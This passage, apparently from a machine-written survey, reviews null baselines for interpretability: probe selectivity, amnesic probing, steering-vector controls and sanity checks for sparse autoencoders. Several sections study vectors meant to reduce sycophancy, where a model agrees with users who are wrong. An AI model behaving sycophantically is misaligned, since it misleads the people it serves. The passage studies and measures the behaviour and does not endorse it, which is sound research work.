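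*Pareto Probing* (2020) instead treated a probe's accuracy and complexity as two goals to report together, since a researcher can game either one alone. Neither approach has replaced the simpler subtraction. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses random tags for each word, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes.

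Selectivity can fail as a measure when the probe isn't a separate classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turns the probing task into a prompt for the language model. This method scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. In response, the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random label. After all, an activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random tag.

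### Keeping the grammar and removing the meaning

Random labels and untrained networks don't remove the other cues in the text. A probe for grammar might partly rely on meaning. In "The chef who met the farmers cooked dinner", for example, the association between chefs and cooking is a clue that "chef" goes with "cooked".

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences whose grammatical structure was known and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with made-up words of the same grammatical type. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions. The claim that the probes extract grammar alone predicts that they will do equally well on both. If they also use meaning, they should do worse on the nonsense.

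Both probes did worse on all three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One probe's score, the percentage of grammatical links between words that it identified correctly, fell by an average of 15.4 points. All three models still beat the baselines on this probe, BERT by 20.4 points. On the other probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, while GPT-2 fell slightly below a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

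The prediction of no change failed, so the original scores were not a pure measure of grammar. The lower scores don't show that the models know little grammar, because the probes had never seen made-up words in training. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that a proper test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few words to do this. BERT's remaining lead is better evidence of syntax than its original score, because the made-up words remove the most obvious rival explanation.

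### Removing the need for the property

A probe may correctly detect a property that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training networks on data where the property was useless.

The networks had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For one training set, the researchers selected about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense using sentences in the past and the present. If networks encode only what their task requires, the probe should have done much worse on the networks trained on past-tense pairs.

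The probe scored almost the same whether the network had ordinary training or was trained on the past tense alone. For one type of network, the scores were 82.9% and 82.8% respectively, where chance was 50%. Results were similar when the probe tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Memorising words can't account for these scores, because the test used different verbs and nouns from the probe's training set.

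Much of the information about tense had come from the word embeddings the networks started with, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and whether the training data varied in tense again made little difference.

They also built an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. They inserted a "c", which had no bearing on the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Training put no pressure on these networks either to encode the letter or to discard it.

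This result limits what any label-based null can establish. A tense probe could have high selectivity and a short description length even if the network doesn't use tense for its task. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one, but this depends on the probe, since a simple one can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

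### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe could do no better than guess the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

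Removing hundreds of directions from BERT's representations could harm its predictions, whatever those directions represent. For each property, "Amnesic Probing" therefore also removed an equal number of random directions. If removing the random directions did as much damage, the paper would conclude that there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After removing probed directions (%) |
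|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

For parts of speech, random removal lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by about 4 points and targeted removal lowered it by about 32, which is good evidence that BERT's predictions depended on those directions. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not lower BERT's prediction accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

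The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control has to match the number of directions. Deleting the directions that encode them cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional activations was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues still count grammatical relations as important, though the difference of about 5 points between the two deletions is weak support. When they repeated the experiment with the input word hidden, so that BERT had to guess it from context, both deletions left accuracy at exactly 4.67%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

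Hiding the word also changed the result for phrases. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it shows that the earlier null result applied to a model whose input included the word it was predicting. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

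To check that they hadn't removed too much, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For parts of speech, this restored the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other information.

A probe's directions may account for more of the variation in the activations than the same number of random directions, and removing them could be more disruptive for that reason alone. Eftekharizadeh's experiment on biased answers had a similar problem, where directions fitted to scrambled labels did far more damage than random ones.

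### Steering with a probe

Researchers often use the direction a probe has learned as a steering vector. Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that linear probes were among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. To find out why, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between a good probe and the difference between averages in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

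The direction a probe learns can differ from the difference between the class averages. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, s + n and n, where s is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the review is. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves s, so its direction is (1, −1). But n has the same average in both kinds of review, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, and so alter the formality unnecessarily.

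Sadeghi and Becker used the family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

scaled to length 1. Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ measures how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes a strong correction for unrelated variation, as the probe does in the example. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To prevent a direction from steering better just because it disturbed the model more, they compared all directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. They also fixed their criteria in advance. The directions that steered about as well as the best steering direction had to lie closer to Δμ than the directions that probed about as well as the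 best probing direction.

This held in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 when the layer varied. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while using Δμ as a probe gave 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

Sentiment seemed different. The best probes steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did better than either, beating Δμ by 27% to 56% on new data. But this advantage could have come from a difference in texts, since the probes used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt was the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was".

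In a control experiment, the probe read the steering prompt itself. The intermediate direction's advantage over Δμ fell from 31% to 3% in Llama and from 56% to 31% in Qwen, and it disappeared in Gemma. The main finding held in all six combinations and became clearer for sentiment. A direction with the λ that suits a typical probe now had 22% to 54% of the effect of Δμ, down from 76% to 100%. The control was imperfect because it also shortened the text used to calculate the directions, which made the probes slightly less accurate. But without it, readers would have been left with a recommendation for steering sentiment that mostly depended on a mismatch between texts.

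Sadeghi and Becker also built a direction for "unknown" from questions that the models could and couldn't answer. Steering towards it made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, the rate of "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised the rate by 7, 9 and 1 points.

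They had predicted that steering towards "unknown" would produce correct answers to no more than 10% of the questions where the model had failed at first but got the answer right in at least one of five further attempts. The rates were 11%, 3% and 3%, so the prediction failed in Llama, though by only about one question out of 71. Steering in random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the few corrections are not evidence that the "unknown" direction helps a model retrieve facts. In these cases the model probably favoured its wrong answer so slightly that steering in almost any direction could change it.

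## What a fair null is for a steering vector

Researchers have compared steering vectors with random ones since the early days of the technique. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from its activations on another, such as "Love". They called the method activation addition. They also added random vectors to GPT-2-XL to check how robust the model was to noise.

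Two of their other checks were closer to predicted nulls. A vector for weddings should help the model predict text about weddings and have little effect on its predictions of other text. The vector lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped about as much on wedding-related text, but raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13.2%.

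Turner and colleagues also tested whether their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked only by inserting the words themselves. The full vector, taken from layer 20 and added there, made GPT-2-XL's writing abusive. When they instead added the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20, the writing was hardly angrier. This suggests that most of the full vector's effect comes from what the first twenty layers compute. But activations are much shorter at the start of the network, as they point out, so the embedding vector was also shorter, which could explain its weaker effect. Scaling the two vectors to the same length would have ruled out that explanation.

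Researchers later usually matched the length of a random control vector to that of the steering vector. This is better than no matching, but random vectors still sample only a narrow range of directions, and vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

### Random vectors are almost perpendicular to the concept

The first problem comes from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Take a random vector in d dimensions and any set of d perpendicular axes, one of which is the concept vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the random vector's cosines with the axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so the average squared cosine with the concept vector is 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is

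1/√d

In GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.025. In a model with 5,120 dimensions it is 0.014, so a random vector with a cosine of 0.3 would be more than 21 standard deviations from the average, which is too unlikely to ever happen in practice.

A random control compares the concept vector only with directions that are almost unrelated to it. This comparison can't distinguish a vector for sentiment from one for emotional intensity, for example. Drawing more random directions only lowers the p-value for the same weak comparison.

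### Equal length, unequal damage

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide an example of the second problem in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story. One probe predicted social events, meaning changes in the relations between characters. They steered two models, Gemma and OLMo, along this probe's direction and measured the average share of events that were social. Their control was a single random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction.

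In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, strong steering away from social events and equally strong steering towards them each lowered Gemma's share by 23.7 percentage points. In both cases, all 30 stories had degenerated into text with no events, which Jung and colleagues scored as zero. The random vector caused no such breakdowns. Someone who had only steered away from social events might have reported a large effect in the predicted direction, along with a random control of equal length that left the stories intact. But the effect would have come from generic disruption, which the random control didn't reveal because it disrupted the model much less.

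Steering had the intended effect on OLMo. With 100 stories per condition, steering at the same multiple of the calibration scale raised the social share by 17.1 points in one direction and lowered it by 24.4 in the other. But the random vector also lowered the share, by 6.6 points at this strength and 7.8 at the highest.

This matters when the random vector is the baseline. At half the strength, steering towards social events raised the share by 3.6 points compared with no steering, which was not distinguishable from zero. Compared with the random vector, the rise was 6.7 points and statistically significant, because the random vector had lowered the share by about 3 points. Reporting both comparisons would let readers see the random vector's effect. Jung and colleagues warn that a single random direction can't show what random directions do in general. *The Rogue Scalpel* provides further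 evidence that random directions have effects of their own.

### Matching the disruption

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. If the unsteered model gives a token x the probability p(x) and the steered model gives it q(x), the KL divergence between them is

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. Luo and colleagues average this over neutral prompts and adjust the strength of each vector until the average lies between 0.09 and 0.11. They never use the behaviour under study to choose the strength.

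For a small push of strength c along a direction v, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. If one value is four times the other, the less disruptive vector needs twice the strength to disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering directions used the same kind of matching.

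Luo and colleagues applied this to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, so that it would stop agreeing with users who are wrong. They built the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA). For each pair i of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer, they subtracted the sycophantic answer's activation from the other's to get a difference dᵢ, then averaged these differences over many pairs. They measured how strongly the model preferred the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Steering raised this preference by 4.23 logits on average.

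They compared the vector with three null families.

- Isotropic vectors point in a completely random direction. Each is z/‖z‖, where the entries of z come from a normal distribution.
- Principal-component vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. Each is Ua/‖Ua‖, where U holds the eight directions and a holds eight random numbers.
- Sign-randomised vectors use the original pairs but randomly swap which answer counts as the positive one. Each is (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where n is the number of pairs and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

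An initial run used 100 draws per family, too few to reach the significance threshold of 0.01. The Holm correction for testing three families multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. The main test used 320 draws per family.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that matched or beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
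|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat every draw from the first two families but missed the threshold against the sign-randomised ones, though it would have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05. The isotropic vectors, which point in random directions, raised the preference by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect.

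### Why shuffled labels can leave the concept in place

Randomly swapping the answers may not destroy the concept. The sign-randomised vectors average out to zero, but any one of them, once rescaled, may point in nearly the same direction as the original. The four that outperformed the original had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every pair gave the same difference, d. The average would be a multiple of d whatever the random signs were, and rescaling would turn it into d or −d. About half of the controls would then be identical to the real vector, so the real vector could never pass the test, however well it represented the concept.

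Real pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues measure the agreement with

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is 1 if all the differences lie along a single line and much smaller if they mostly point in unrelated directions. It also roughly predicts the standard deviation of the cosines. Averaging n randomly signed differences leaves a component along u of typical size rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, in a vector of typical length rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives A. The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem.

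For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The standard deviation was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of layer and training pairs examined, but these all came from two related series of Qwen models.

The p-value is still valid despite the overlap. If the labels meant nothing, swapping the two answers in a pair would make no difference, so the real vector would be one more draw from the sign-randomised family. But the overlap makes a failure harder to interpret, because a good vector built from consistent pairs is compared with controls that contain much of the same concept. The overlap may also partly explain why scrambled directions reproduced so much of the cue's effect in Eftekharizadeh's study of biased answers, although his fitting procedure was different. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines with any control of this kind.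 Both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

Because they had kept the random seed, they could reconstruct all 960 control vectors and compare each one's effect with its cosine.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
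| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1 (the real vector) | 4.23 | 100% |

Direction clearly matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way reverse the effect. But vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the real one, an angle of about 73 degrees, still had 73% of its effect. These results are good evidence that the sycophancy vector points in a useful general direction, but not that it is the single direction for sycophancy. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The table also pools three families that differ in more than their cosines.

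### A failed test and the controls that passed it

The registered rule required the vector to have a large average effect and to do well on the questions where steering helped least. Luo and colleagues measured the second requirement by the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, close to the 5th percentile. It was −1.5, so steering made the model more sycophantic on those questions. This was not unusually good compared with any of the three families (corrected p-values between 0.79 and 0.97). The overall verdict was therefore negative, and the team kept it after discovering the overlap in the sign-randomised family.

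A vector's failure on the test means little if no vector could have passed. To check this, they registered a positive control, a vector for continuing English text in French, which passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These runs used 512 questions, 999 draws per family and a more balanced way of choosing the random signs, so they don't show how sensitive the original test was. None of the three passes holds up under a check that allows the two answers in a pair to be slightly less interchangeable than the test assumes.

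Luo and colleagues also checked which vectors their test could detect. They made artificial vectors with a known cosine with the behaviour's gradient, the direction in which the preference for the non-sycophantic answer rises fastest. In a version of the test with 100 draws per family, vectors with a cosine of 0.20 beat the 95th percentile of all three families reliably enough to count as detected, but those with a cosine of 0.15 did not. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so the test could easily miss a vector like it. This supports their own reading that they had failed to establish a specific effect but had not ruled one out.

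### The same controls across seven behaviours

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used similar controls much more widely, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on one set of data, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks, and fixed them before testing. This produced 109 distinct settings. For each, Raj drew 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 vectors with shuffled labels (the same sign flips as in SteerCheck) and 20 random vectors with equal KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours.

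Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. The average for every control in every model was within 1.4 points of zero. The table gives the share of settings in which the real vector had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Model | Equal length | Shuffled labels | Equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
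| Llama 3.1 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions. The comparison with random vectors is strong evidence for this, even when the random vectors disturb the model as much as the real ones do. The averages for shuffled labels are misleading, because a sign-randomised vector is as likely to point against the concept as towards it. The average effect will therefore be close to zero even if many individual vectors steer well. In Llama 3.1 the average for shuffled labels was 0.3 points, yet the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile in only about half of the settings. This fits the overlap that Luo and colleagues found, although Raj doesn't report the cosines.

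Twenty draws are also too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, so Raj treats these percentages as descriptive. They are more convincing together than any one is alone, because the real vectors did better across many models and behaviours.

### Reversing the vector

A reversed vector is a useful control because it has the same length as the original and, for small pushes, causes about the same disruption, as measured by KL divergence. Reversing the vector should reverse the effect if the vector carries the concept, but both versions should move the behaviour the same way if the effect comes from generic disruption, as they did when Jung and colleagues steered Gemma.

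The sycophancy vector in SteerCheck did well on this test. The original vector changed the preference by +4.23, and its reverse changed it by −3.90. Raj's results were more mixed when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 4 for sycophancy or hallucination. The average sycophancy rating was 1.35 with the reversed vector, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the original. The average hallucination rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with either the original or the reversed vector. The hallucination vector had shifted the multiple-choice answers as intended, but in free writing it may simply have made the models less accurate.

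Raj also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, which the vectors had no reason to affect. Accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points on average, even though every setting had met a 3-point limit on the benchmarks used for selection. The test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Still, vectors that beat random controls on the behaviour they were meant to steer also damaged an unrelated ability.

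### When the user is right

Reversing a vector reverses everything in it, including anything that correlated with the concept in the training pairs. In SteerCheck's pairs, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector for saying "No" would have raised the score, and its reverse would have lowered it. None of the three null families can reveal this confound, because it is in the real vector.

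Luo and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the vector makes the model contradict the user whether or not the user is right. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who gets the fact wrong and one from a user who gets it right. A vector that promotes truth should help on the first prompt and do no harm on the second. They set the limit for harm in advance at a fall of 0.10 in the score for the correct answer.

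They scored answers in two ways in both Qwen and DeepSeek. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score by more than the limit when the user was right, as general contrariness would. The exception was one of the scores in Qwen, and even there the share of correct choices when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, a difference of one question.

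People who rated the models' free answers reached a different verdict. In DeepSeek, steering increased the share of correct answers by 17.2 points when the user was wrong and did no detectable harm when the user was right, so it passed. In Qwen, the increase was only 1.6 points. A limit of 64 tokens cut off nearly all the answers, so these results may not carry over to longer ones. But they show that the verdict on a vector can depend on how the researcher collects the answers.

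### Changing what the letters mean

Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with a letter. If the answer a vector should promote always had the same letter in the training examples, the vector might promote that letter rather than the answer itself. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters meant.

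The main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in different settings as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. In the prompts used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector pointing from taboo to expected made the models favour C over A. That vector may represent expected behaviour, or only the letter C.

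Gao and colleagues then changed the key, for example so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector for expected behaviour should now favour A and give C no special advantage. They measured how strongly the vector favoured C over A, as under the original key, and A over B, as the new key requires. The table gives averages over four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

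| Meaning of A / B / C | Push along the original letters | Push along the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With every new key, the vectors had a stronger effect along the original letters than along the intended meanings. They had beaten the random vectors by a wide margin under the original key, and that result did not reveal the problem.

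In another control, Gao and colleagues kept the letters out of the vectors by rebuilding them from activations at the end of the scenario, before the models had read the question or the options. The push along the original letters fell by 98.3%, and scaling the new vectors up to the original length did not restore it. The push along the intended meanings was also tiny, so removing the letters didn't uncover a strong vector for social norms.

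They also split each original vector into two parts. One part lay along the few directions that most affect the model's choice between letters. It had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the push along the original letters, while the other part kept 1.0%. To test whether any push along those few directions would have done the same, they drew random vectors within them. These disturbed the models' choices almost as much but had less than 5% of the effect on the original letters. This control is much more demanding than drawing random vectors from the whole space, because the random vectors lie along the same few directions and cause about as much disruption.

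The result doesn't hold for every model and dataset. When the order of the options also varied and X, Y and Z or numbers replaced the letters, Qwen followed the meanings more than the letters, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma still followed the letters. The models split the same way on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On a third dataset, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average push followed the meanings under every new key. That experiment used different layers and strengths, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

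The test also suggests a remedy, which is to build a vector under each of the six possible keys and average them. Averaging reduced the preference for the original letters in all four models, and only Mistral still had a slight preference for them.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss real effects. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free writing but not in the multiple-choice test. By contrast, the refusal vector strongly shifted the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in free writing.

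### What each control can rule out

Each control removes some explanations for a steering effect and leaves others standing.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of this length would have the same effect | The real vector may disrupt the model more, or carry a related concept |
| Random vector with equal KL | Any vector that disturbs neutral text this much would have the same effect | The real vector may carry a related concept, or disrupt the test prompts more than the neutral ones |
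| Random mixture of principal components | Any push along the main directions of variation would have the same effect | The real vector may carry a related concept |
| Shuffled labels | The same examples and procedure would give an equally good vector without the labels | Anything that always goes with the labels, such as "No". A failure may come from overlap with the real vector |
| Reversed vector | The effect is damage that occurs whichever way the model is pushed | Anything else in the vector, which reverses too |
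| Unrelated task, or a case where the concept should make no difference | The vector has broad side effects on the cases tested | Side effects on other cases |
| New meanings for the answer letters | The vector promotes a letter | Whether the effect occurs in free writing |

None of the random controls contains a definite concept other than the intended one. Adding a vector for an unrelated concept as a control, as researchers have done in tests of whether models know they are being evaluated, partly addresses this. To rule out a particular rival explanation, such as emotional intensity, the researcher would need a vector for that rival or prompts that separate it from the intended concept.

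The necessary controls depend on the claim. Gao and colleagues accept a comparison with random vectors of equal length as sufficient evidence that a vector moves a particular score. They ask for tests with changed answer keys for claims about what the vector controls in a multiple-choice test, and for tests with free writing for the claim that it controls what the model writes.

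## Nulls for features, attention heads and circuits

A researcher building a steering vector chooses the concept in advance. With SAE features, circuits and attention heads (the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens), a person or an algorithm usually searches through many candidates and reports the ones that score well. This makes a random control less convincing. Suppose 1% of random candidates would pass some test by luck. A search through 300 of them will find at least one that passes with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The best candidate from a search will therefore tend to beat a single random one even if there was nothing to find. For a fair comparison, the null must include a search with as much freedom as the original. Méloux and colleagues do this by repeating the whole method on every random network.

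### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
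- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appears

The noise version is a negative control. A word no longer has a consistent vector, so features can't track words and should score close to chance.

An SAE has too many features for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model write an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it. Heap and colleagues gave a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the explanation whether the feature was active on those tokens. They scored these judgments by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for 100 features from each SAE.

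In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. The explanation scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits earlier work that found a clear gap in one-layer transformers.

The features themselves were different. In the random models, most of the features responded to one word or a few. One was active on "trainers", another on "tasks" and another on "small". A word detector is easy to explain, so it gets a good score. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity,

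H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. It is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but in random models it stayed low. High entropy alone proves little, because features in the noise control had it too. But only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a good explanation score, meaning that they responded to many different words and still had a describable pattern.

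Random networks may do so well because they preserve sparse structure already in their inputs. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few underlying features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the same features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

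### Freezing part of the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The paper froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

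The table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier can detect a concept such as sentiment from the one or five features that best match it. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
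|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On a test of automated explanations, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on the usual measures, and that good scores on those measures therefore aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

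That overstates the match, because no single baseline does well on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained SAEs on probing, and the soft-frozen one comes closest on causal editing. Across several layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Some of the ties are also uninformative. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so the test could hardly have told them apart.

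The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) with a direction perpendicular to that point. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so training can bring a soft-frozen feature much closer to a real concept than chance would. The fully frozen decoder is a better null for the claim that the SAE learned useful directions. It scored far lower on causal editing (0.554 against 0.720), which is some evidence that the learned directions matter in that layer.

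The probing result is harder to dismiss. These SAEs have 73,728 features, and the test picks the best one for each concept. With so many candidates, some will match "sentiment" by chance, even if their directions are random. The frozen SAEs are a fair null because they have just as many features to choose from. They score within a few points of the trained SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the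 directions and the others 7% to 9%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, even when such features exist.

### Published circuits against random ones

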